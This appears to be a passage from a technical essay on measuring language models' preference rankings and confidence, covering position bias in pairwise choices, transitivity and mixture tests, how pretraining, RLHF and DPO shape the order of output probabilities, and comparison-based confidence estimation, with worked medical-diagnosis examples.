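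The order of presentation is a more serious problem for the models Wasson and colleagues tested. Swapping the two options in every pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of the six groups of descriptions, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none. In one group, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other.

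A transitivity test can fail to detect that a model is choosing by position. Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare reflux, heart attack, muscle strain and embolism in pairs, always listing them in that order. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking. If the researcher swaps the order within every pair, the same model will produce the reverse ranking, which is just as consistent.

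The order of the options may matter most when a model is unsure. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked JEV in both orders which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates. JEV changed its choice in 11% of pairs when it gave that choice a probability of 50% to 70%, in only 0.03% when the probability was 85% to 95%, and never when it was above 95%. Order can therefore change how JEV ranks items that are close together, but it rarely affects clear differences. Among the five models in Wasson and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had the most decisive and most stable rankings, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

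### What averaging can create

Researchers often deal with position effects by averaging over both orders. If a model picks reflux 95% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%. Averaging removes a constant bias toward one position and may reveal a slight preference for reflux. But in any single conversation, position affects the answer far more than the diagnosis does.

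When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as people do. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it on each of the twelve sets.

They report that each model's average ranking matched none of its separate rankings for the six groups of descriptions. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking for one group. A reader who saw only the averages would attribute to each of the other three models a ranking that it didn't show for any group.

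If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. The average can also fit a mixture when the separate sets don't. Averaging can create or destroy weak transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has a 90% probability of choosing A over B, 60% of choosing B over C and 90% of choosing A over C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. In another set, these probabilities are 20%, 90% and 0%, which gives B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle where, more often than not, A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

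### Do models switch between rankings?

Chawla and colleagues find that a mixture often explains language models' choices better than a single ranking does, while Wasson and colleagues find that most sets of choices don't fit any mixture. Both findings can be true because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Chawla and colleagues left out all the choices for some pairs, fitted a mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and compared their errors in predicting the missing choices. The mixture usually did at least as well, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car.

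A model can have a clear ranking and still fail the mixture test used by Wasson and colleagues, because the test requires a mixture to fit exactly. Suppose p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both 99% and p(A, C) is 90%. The ranking is clear and the model follows it closely, but no mixture fits, because p(A, C) would have to be at least 98%. One of Llama 4's sets passed the 90% certainty test but failed the mixture test.

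The studies also collected choices differently. Wasson and colleagues used first-token probabilities with reasoning turned off, and analysed each order of presentation separately. Chawla and colleagues used completed answers, which some models gave only after reasoning, and fitted the mixture to choices combined across wordings and orders. Combining choices in this way can make a mixture fit, so some of the rankings in their mixture might come from differences between prompts. When they tested each wording and order separately, violations of strong transitivity remained, but those tests don't show that the same mixture still fits.

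*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all now obsolete, on choices between gambles with different prizes and chances of winning. It compared weak transitivity and the mixture rule with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture rule and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

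The mixture rule usually described the choices better, but that doesn't show that the models had several rankings. A model that chose at random on every question would also fit a mixture, one in which every possible ranking has the same weight. So would a model that always picked the first gamble, because Song and colleagues combined both orders of presentation and the model would pick each gamble half the time. A mixture is more informative when the choices are far from 50% and the same rankings reappear in new data.

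### What forced choice hides

If two outcomes win equally often, the model may rank them equally or have no basis for comparing them. It may also always pick the option listed first, so that each outcome wins in one of the two orders, or it may use two opposite rankings equally often.

Looking at each order separately would reveal a preference for whichever option is listed first. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because a forced choice doesn't allow the answers "equal" or "can't compare". Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, but this helps only if the researcher lets the language model answer that two options are tied. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which concerns people's choices, distinguishes indifference from inner conflict and finds that ignoring ties makes it harder to learn what someone values.

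Adding a reply for ties solves only part of the problem. Denney and DiGiuseppe let JEV answer that two statements were "equal or incomparable", which combines two different attitudes. The wording of a question can also affect whether a model reports a tie. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a description of someone's preferences, including ties, and asks for the top few items. Gemini kept none of the ties that crossed the cutoff and GPT kept 60% when the question didn't mention a particular item, but all the models kept at least 90% when it also asked about one.

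Forced choice can also make a ranking look more complete than it is. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and more consistently across versions of the same question, which they interpret as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming more complete. But a model can be decisive without a basis for its choice. If it has no information about two rare diseases, it might always pick the one with the more familiar name. The researcher would see a win rate of 100% and no cycles, and could not tell from the choices that the model had never compared how likely the diseases were.

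## Does the order of a model's output probabilities show what it believes?

A model's token probabilities always form a ranking, even though its forced choices may not. Whether that ranking reflects the model's beliefs depends on what the probabilities track after training. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then adjust it with examples of good replies and with rewards.

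### What predicting text teaches

During pretraining, the model reads a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that step is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss for a given context is the cross-entropy:

L(q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ)

Here pᵢ is how often token i follows this context in the text, and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. To prove this, we subtract the loss at q = p from the loss at any other q, which leaves

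KL(p, q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose 60% of the patient notes with a certain opening continue with "reflux" and 40% with "angina". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. If it reverses the order, with 0.4 and 0.6, the loss rises to 0.75. If it keeps the order but exaggerates, with 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.98. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model for ranking the words in the wrong order, and also for giving them inaccurate probabilities when the order is right.

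An ideal predictor would correctly rank the continuations of the text it models, but it would be ranking strings by how often people write them. In a film script, a man who clutches his chest is probably having a heart attack, however common that is among real patients. A predictor that had learned from both scripts and hospital notes could rank "heart attack" first in the script and "reflux" first in the notes, and both rankings would be correct. Only the ranking from the notes would help a doctor diagnose a real patient.

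### Several names for one diagnosis

Even when the text tracks the truth, one outcome can have several names. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.30, "myocardial infarction" 0.25 and "stroke" 0.45. The first two name the same diagnosis, which is the most likely, with a total probability of 0.55. But "stroke" is the most likely string, so a researcher who ranked the strings would wrongly put stroke first.

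How a model divides probability between phrases with the same meaning can also depend on the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same assessment of a patient. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. Which phrase is more likely changes, but their combined probability stays at 0.60.

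Adding up the probabilities of synonyms gives a probability for each meaning, but these may still not be the right probabilities for the patient's possible states. Dixon proposes also fitting a correction on cases where the right probabilities are available. In the same example, the correction might turn 0.60 for urgent language and 0.25 for routine language into 0.51 and 0.48, which keeps the order but makes the two states almost equally likely.

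Base models are often well calibrated over meanings, which is surprising because pretraining compares strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose that when a model gives one meaning a 70% probability, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by taking some probability away from every string with that meaning. If pretraining finds easy improvements like this one, the miscalibration should disappear. But the improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes its first word, which meaning it will probably express.

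To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Base models that reasoned first were poorly calibrated on mathematics, as we would expect if they couldn't predict their answers before working them out.

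This is good evidence that a base model's probabilities over meanings track how likely its answers are to be correct. But the test covers only the top meaning for each question, so a model could pass by giving its top diagnosis the right probability every time, even if it ordered the other three at random.

### The generator–validator gap

A model's generator score for an answer is the log probability it gives to producing that answer. Its validator score is its log-odds of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. If both scores came from the same beliefs, we might expect them to rank answers the same way.

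The order of a model's output probabilities often doesn't show what it believes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. When asked whether poodles are mammals, the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". But "mammal" is a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", and the pair ranks only 554th among the paper's examples by generator score. Conversely, "fruit" is the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

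The poodle example may not involve any conflict. "Dog" is also a correct continuation and likely gets much of the probability, so a low generator score for "mammal" doesn't imply doubt. The olive example is harder to explain this way because the model rejects the answer it is most likely to give.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the gap by the correlation between the two scores across many candidate answers, using the log-odds of an answer's first token as the generator score. For questions about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, the correlation in Gemma-2-2B was 0.76. This is partly because both scores were higher for correct answers. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. On a task about which words can replace others in a sentence, the overall correlation was 0.58.

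They then trained models to give higher validator scores to the answers with higher generator scores. The correlation between the two scores rose by an average of 0.318 and reached 0.94 on categories. But on the word-replacement task, the share of candidates that Gemma's generator classified correctly fell from 78% to 51%. Training two rankings to agree can therefore make one of them worse, and their agreement doesn't show which one reflected the model's beliefs before training.

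### Correcting for frequency

A generator score depends both on whether the model considers an answer correct and on how common that answer is. A model asked for an example of a noble gas is much more likely to say "helium" than "oganesson", although both are correct. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how generator and validator scores should be related in an agent with consistent beliefs.

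The agent is unsure which answers are valid. Let v be a complete list that marks every possible answer as valid or invalid, and let p(v) be the agent's credence in that list. The validator's probability for an answer y is the total credence in the lists that mark it valid:

V(y) = sum of p(v) over all lists v where y is valid

To produce an answer, the agent draws a list at random according to its credences, then picks one of the answers that the list marks valid. It picks y with probability π(y | v), which can favour common words but is zero if y is invalid. The overall probability of producing y is therefore

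G(y) = sum of p(v) × π(y | v) over all lists v where y is valid

Dividing G(y) by V(y) gives the average of π(y | v) over the lists where y is valid. If we call this average a(y), then G(y) = V(y) × a(y).

Now suppose someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. It draws a list in the same way but picks only from the answers marked invalid. Let W(y) be its probability of producing y, and let b(y) be the average probability of picking y over the lists where y is invalid. Then W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × b(y). Dividing the first result by the second and rearranging gives

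V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [G(y) / W(y)] × r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

The left side is the validator's odds. On the right, G and W are both probabilities that a researcher can read from a model by asking for a correct answer and then for an incorrect one. The residual r is the problem, because it depends on how the agent would pick its words under each possible list, which nobody can observe. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that a common phrase is about as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so that r is close to 1. Taking logarithms then gives the corrected score:

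corrected score = log G(y) − log W(y)

Suppose a doctor asks for a condition that can cause chest pain. The agent gives "heart attack" a 90% chance of being valid and "aortic dissection", a tear in the body's main artery, a 95% chance. It picks "heart attack" half the time when that answer is available and "aortic dissection" 2% of the time, whether the doctor wants a right answer or a wrong one.

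| Answer | V | G | W | G/W | Validator's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 9 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 | 19 |

The generator ranks "heart attack" far above "aortic dissection", but the ratio G/W ranks "aortic dissection" first, as the validator does. This works only because r is 1 for both answers. If the agent would pick "aortic dissection" 10% of the time as a wrong answer but only 2% of the time as a right one, W rises to 0.005 and the ratio falls to 3.8. The corrected score would then rank "heart attack" first, even though the agent's beliefs haven't changed.

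The correction matters less when exactly one answer is valid, as with the smoker's diagnoses. Each possible list of valid answers then gives the agent only one to pick, so a(y) is 1 and G(y) equals V(y). As long as each diagnosis has one name, the generator's order is already the order of the agent's beliefs. But this assumes that the agent draws its answers at random in proportion to its credences. An agent that always gave its best guess would never produce the other three diagnoses, so its output probabilities wouldn't show how it ranked them.

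A language model isn't an ideal agent, so whether the correction helps in practice has to be tested. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on following instructions, writing Python code and naming members of a category. They got one estimate of W by asking the model for a wrong answer, and another by using the answer's probability when no question came before it. The table gives the results before any extra training. Each cell shows how often a correct answer had a higher generator score than an incorrect one (50% is chance), followed by the correlation with the validator score.

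| Task | Raw score | Corrected by asking for a wrong answer | Corrected by probability without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 57.5%, 0.16 | 64.5%, 0.25 | 81.0%, 0.44 |
| Python code | 65.7%, 0.34 | 71.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.22 |
| Categories | 66.9%, 0.32 | 81.2%, 0.48 | 77.7%, 0.50 |

The model was Gemma-4-31B for code and Gemma-2-9B for the other tasks. Both corrections made the generator better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on every task. They also mostly brought it closer to the validator, although the second made the correlation worse on code. Neither correction was best throughout, which suggests that r isn't always close to 1.

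They then trained models so that corrected scores and validator scores would rank answers to the same question in the same order, and added examples with known right and wrong answers. In the best cases, the correlation with the validator was about 27 points higher than with any earlier method. In five of six tests, the trained generators were at least as good as the best alternative at separating right from wrong answers. The exception was Qwen-3.5-9B on code, where ordinary training on labelled examples reached 94.1% and the new method 88.9%. Validator accuracy didn't fall, and on code it rose by 14 to 17 points.

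Leaving the correction out of the training made results worse on all three tasks, but only slightly for categories. The experiments used fixed sets of candidate answers, many of them unlikely, so they don't show that the models' own first choices improved.

### How reward reorders answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a program fits a score to each reply, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. That score is the reward. Developers then train the model to produce replies with high rewards, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, known as the reference model:

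average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the new model's distribution over replies, π₀ is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it becomes large if the new model often gives replies that the reference model would rarely give.

The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. If R(y) is the reward for reply y, raising π(y) slightly changes the objective at a rate of R(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every reply, because otherwise moving some probability from one reply to another would improve the objective. Solving for π(y) gives

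π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and β is 1. B overtakes A if 0.4 × exp(R(B)) is greater than 0.6 × exp(R(A)), which happens when B's reward exceeds A's by more than log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, B ends up with a probability of 0.64. If β is 0.1 instead, a difference of just over 0.04 is enough to reverse the order.

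The reward doesn't have to reflect how likely an answer is to be correct. If raters like cautious replies, naming a heart attack might get a reward 2 units higher than naming any other diagnosis. With β at 1, the smoker's probabilities would change from 0.61 to about 0.25 for reflux, from 0.22 to 0.68 for heart attack, from 0.14 to 0.06 for muscle strain, and from 0.03 to 0.01 for embolism. A doctor who saw only the new probabilities couldn't tell whether the model had learned something about this patient or had learned that its raters like caution.

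Rewards can also favour common wording. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who rate replies tend to prefer those to which base models give a higher probability, even among equally correct replies. If the reward for a reply includes β × log π₀(y), the formula above squares each reference probability before rescaling. This has the same effect as halving the temperature, which keeps the strings in the same order but can reorder the diagnoses they express. In the earlier example, "stroke" rises from 0.45 to 0.57, while the two names for a heart attack fall from a total of 0.55 to 0.43. Stroke was already the most likely string, and it now becomes the most likely diagnosis too.

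Trained models can also assign very different probabilities to options that they have no reason to rank. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the leading logit was more than 14 above its rival, which made one option over a million times as probable as the other. These models can describe an even distribution in words, so it would be a mistake to read such a gap as confidence that one option is more likely.

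### Rewarding only the right answer

For questions with checkable answers, developers often give a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This seems closer than cross-entropy to rewarding true beliefs, but it determines much less of the order of the model's output probabilities.

Suppose reflux is the right diagnosis. The average reward is then the probability of answering "reflux", so two models that both give it 0.90 get the same average reward. This is true even if one gives 0.07 to heart attack, 0.02 to muscle strain and 0.01 to embolism, and the other swaps the figures for heart attack and embolism. The reward therefore has no effect on the order of the wrong answers.

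When several answers are right, a reward that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't determine how the model ranks them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always gives one right answer scores the same as a model that spreads its probability over all of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same for written-out solutions to mathematics problems.

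In theory, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's order among the wrong answers, and likewise among the right ones. The factor exp(R/β) is the same for every answer within each group, so their probabilities keep the same ratios. With β at 0.5, the smoker's four probabilities become about 0.92, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and heart attack is still more likely than muscle strain by a ratio of 22 to 14. If the reference model had this order wrong, the reward won't correct it.

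In practice, training may not reach the ideal distribution. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to repeat one right answer, but may be unable to represent the reference model's full distribution over right answers. A weak penalty then pushes it toward repetition. In a small demonstration, a model generated sequences of three symbols and got a reward if the first symbol matched the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were right, but the model had no access to the first symbol when it generated the last. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence, although the ideal distribution gave about half its probability to the six right sequences that don't repeat one symbol. Some developers now leave out the penalty, the only part of the objective that favours keeping the old order.

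A model that sees many patients with the same symptoms can't give each one the right diagnosis, because their diagnoses differ. Suppose 60% have reflux and 40% have angina, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each right answer. If it says "reflux" with probability q and "angina" otherwise, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when q is 0.6. Rewarding only right answers therefore trains the model to name the most likely diagnosis every time, and its output probabilities no longer show how likely the other diagnoses are.

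With a KL penalty, the ideal model's probabilities would still be in the right order. The average reward for naming a diagnosis is the share p of patients who have it. If the reference probabilities are also p, the new ones are proportional to p × exp(p/β), which increases with p. With β at 0.5, the smoker's probabilities become 0.79, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.01, which are overconfident but in the same order.

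Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models that had gone through the second stage of training were overconfident in this way, giving their top answers more probability than their accuracy justified. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good replies, both trained only with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on people's preferences, was much worse calibrated.

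### Do trained models rank preferred replies higher?

If the formula for the ideal model described real training, a model trained on preferences would usually give the preferred reply in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs where it does this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found ranking accuracies below 60% on most common datasets for models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, all now obsolete.

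They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefer reply w to reply l, the ideal model has

π(w)/π(l) = [π₀(w)/π₀(l)] × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

For Zephyr, this formula implied a ranking accuracy of about 99%, but the actual accuracy was 42%. Length explains part of the gap, because each extra token lowers a reply's probability, while people usually prefer longer replies. After an adjustment for length, Zephyr's accuracy was 54%, compared with an ideal of about 98%.

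Zephyr's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For each pair, it lowers the loss

−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss depends on how far the model has moved each reply from its reference probability, so it can fall a long way while the rejected reply stays more probable. When Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia model in this way, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point where its loss on new data was lowest.

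If the reference model makes the rejected reply exp(c) times as probable as the preferred one, preference training provably corrects the order only when the loss falls to −log σ(βc) or lower. The loss is 0.693 before training. For two long replies, c might be 50, and with β at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to 0.007. For two short answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, c is 0.41, and the loss only has to fall to 0.673. Low ranking accuracy on long replies therefore doesn't show that preference training can't reorder one-word diagnoses.

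Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) show in *AMaPO* that DPO can give too little weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected reply 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice as probable. The order is still wrong, but because the ratio has improved by a factor of 50, the pair's weight in the training update has fallen from 1/2 to 1/51 (with β = 1). Their method gives more weight to pairs that are still in the wrong order, and it achieves higher ranking accuracy than DPO.

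Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train models on rankings of five replies instead of pairs. They prove that the ideal model follows the ranking if β is no larger than the difference in learned scores divided by the logarithm of the probability ratio, for every two neighbouring replies that the reference model has in the wrong order. With A at 0.6, B at 0.4 and β at 1, this condition requires a score difference of at least 0.41, the same threshold as before. In tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, their method brought the order of the models' probabilities closer to the target ranking than earlier methods did. The tests used only rankings with clear gaps between replies, which are probably easier to learn.

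Some reported accuracies are weaker measures of how a model ranks replies. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the accuracy built into DPO's loss counts a pair as correct if training has raised the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the other reply's, even if both replies became less probable. A model could therefore score 100% on this measure and still give the preferred reply the lower probability in every pair.

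Preference training can even reverse a correct order. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of direct preference optimization (DPO) with three options and a model so simple that it can raise the first option's probability only by lowering the second's. DPO put the options in the wrong order and left the model with a lower average reward than before training. When the data contained ten comparisons of each pair, the average reward rose. Real models are far more flexible, but the example shows that the resulting order can depend on which pairs people compared.

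Ranking accuracy measures agreement with people's preferences, so a high score isn't evidence that the order of a model's output probabilities reflects its beliefs. Haldar and colleagues, for instance, took their target rankings from a model that scores the quality of replies. If raters prefer a reply for its tone or caution, successful training moves the order further from likelihood. Where Chen and colleagues found that training failed to produce the preferred order, the model's ranking would then retain more of what the base model learned from text.

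### When output order is belief order

We can combine these influences in one formula. Suppose the reference model is an ideal predictor of text that tracks the truth, and further training reaches its ideal result. If string s expresses outcome m, then

log π(s) = log P(m) + log P(s | m) + R(s)/β + constant

P(m) is the model's credence in the outcome m, P(s | m) is how often it would express m with the string s, and R(s) is the reward for s. The order of the strings matches the order of the credences if, for every pair, the difference in P(m) is too large for P(s | m) and R(s) to reverse.

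The credences for the smoker are 0.22 in heart attack and 0.14 in muscle strain, which differ by 0.45 in log probability. If the model writes "heart attack" only half the time when it means that diagnosis but always writes "muscle strain" when it means that one, the strings have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.14, which reverses their order. A reward difference of 0.05 in favour of muscle strain would also reverse the order if β is 0.1. Reflux and heart attack differ by 1.02, so reversing their order would take about twice as much distortion. The top of a ranking with large gaps is therefore more trustworthy than the order of outcomes that are close together.

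A researcher can reduce the effect of wording by adding up the probabilities of all the names for each outcome, or by labelling the outcomes with letters, asking the model for a letter, and shuffling the labels. The frequency correction can help when a question has many right answers, but when the outcomes are mutually exclusive it may add errors if r differs between them.

The effect of reward is harder to remove, because developers rarely publish the rewards they used. If the base model is available, a researcher can compare its order with the trained model's. If both models give the same order, the rewards haven't reversed it. If the orders differ, the cause could be the rewards or something the model learned during the second stage, and the probabilities alone can't distinguish the two.

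The assumption that text tracks the truth has to hold for the particular prompt. If emergency doctors list the most dangerous diagnosis first in their notes, an ideal predictor continuing such a note will give "heart attack" a higher probability than "reflux", even if other prompts would show that it has learned reflux is more common.

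## Are comparisons of confidence more reliable than stated numbers?

So far we have ranked possible answers to one question, such as the smoker's four diagnoses. Researchers also rank questions by how confident a model is in its answer to each. Suppose a model diagnoses reflux in the smoker and a broken wrist in a skateboarder. The model might be more confident about the wrist, but that wouldn't show whether it ranks a heart attack above a muscle strain for the smoker.

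A model's confidence could predict which questions it gets right without helping anyone choose between two answers to the same question. For example, the model might give 90% to any plausible answer to an easy question and 50% to any plausible answer to a hard one.

### Good order and good numbers

Selective accuracy is a model's accuracy on the questions where its confidence is highest, for example the top half. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both measures depend only on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their values. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins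 by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model 1 gives its right answers confidences of 99%, 98% and so on down to 93%, and its wrong answers 92%, 91% and 90%. Model 2 gives every answer 70%.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 94.5% | 70% |
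| Calibration error, with one bin | 24.5 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selective accuracy on the surest seven | 100% | 70% on average |

Model 1 ranks its answers perfectly, but its stated confidences are inaccurate. Model 2, like the earlier model that gave every diagnosis 70%, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank its answers. With wide bins, a model can have zero calibration error even if it ranks every wrong answer above every right one. For example, if a model gave its seven right answers 67% and its three wrong ones 77%, its average confidence would be 70%, the same as its accuracy. With a single bin from 60% to 80%, its calibration error would be zero.

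The contrast also appears in real models. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its uncertainty, using two different rewards. On school mathematics problems that were not in the training data, the two versions had almost the same AUROC, 66.9% and 66.7%, but their calibration errors were 33.3% and 3.2%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a standard called rank-calibration, which requires that lower uncertainty go with better answers on average. Let U be the uncertainty score of an answer, and let reg(u) be the average correctness of answers with a score of u. The score is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

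P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

Under perfect rank-calibration, the 10% of answers with the lowest uncertainty are also the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between these two rankings.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%, 60% when it is 95% and 30% when it is 90%. Its confidence is badly calibrated but perfectly rank-calibrated. Huang and colleagues prove that if answers are either right or wrong, we can always rescale a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated one without changing the order. The rescaling replaces each score with the model's accuracy at that score, so 99% becomes 80%. But we need an answer key to find those accuracies.

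Rank-calibration alone doesn't make an order useful. If the three accuracies were 51%, 50% and 49%, the confidence would still be perfectly rank-calibrated, but its AUROC would be only about 0.51 with equal numbers of answers at each level.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, suspected that comparing confidence in two answers would be easier for models than putting a number on confidence in one. In their method, relative confidence estimation, the model first answers every question. The researchers then show it two of the questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?"

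Each question meets several randomly chosen opponents, as in a tournament, and a scoring method turns the wins and losses into a ranking. Shrivastava and colleagues tried Bradley–Terry scores and two systems for rating players of games, Elo and TrueSkill. In Elo, all questions start with the same score. If the winner of a comparison has a score of w and the loser has l, the method calculates how likely that win was:

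P = 1 / (1 + 10^((l − w)/K))

It then adds K × (1 − P) to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, where K is a constant the researcher chooses. If the two scores were equal, P is 1/2 and the winner gains K/2. If the winner was K points behind, P is 1/11 and it gains about 0.91K, so surprising results change the scores more. TrueSkill also tracks the uncertainty in each question's score.

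The researchers compared this method with two others on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, using up to 250 questions from each. In the direct method, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. In repeated sampling, it did this 15 times, and the researchers combined the results into one answer and one confidence. They scored each method by its selective accuracy, averaged over every possible share of questions kept. The table gives the gains from comparisons in percentage points.

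| Model | Gain over direct numbers | Gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to its stated numbers already being good. Repeated sampling tended to do better on commonsense questions, while comparisons did better on most science questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison made its results slightly worse, because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

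The gain over repeated sampling is harder to interpret than the gain over direct numbers. Average selective accuracy rises when a model gets more answers right, as well as when its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Model 1 scores about 94% with a perfect ranking, but a model that got 95% of its answers right and gave them all the same confidence would score 95%. Repeated sampling can change a model's final answers, so part of the difference between the methods could come from the answers rather than the confidence. The table also uses the best of three scoring methods for each model, although all three gave similar results.

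The coarseness of stated numbers may explain much of the gain over the direct method. In earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of all questions across 12 datasets, and questions with the same number can't be ranked. A tournament breaks these ties. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes another way to break them that needs no extra queries. It weights the digits that a model could have written by their token probabilities. If a model gave "90" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4, for instance, its confidence would be 86%. On classification tasks, this raised a similar measure of selective accuracy by 2.3 points over ordinary stated numbers.

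### Where comparisons do worse

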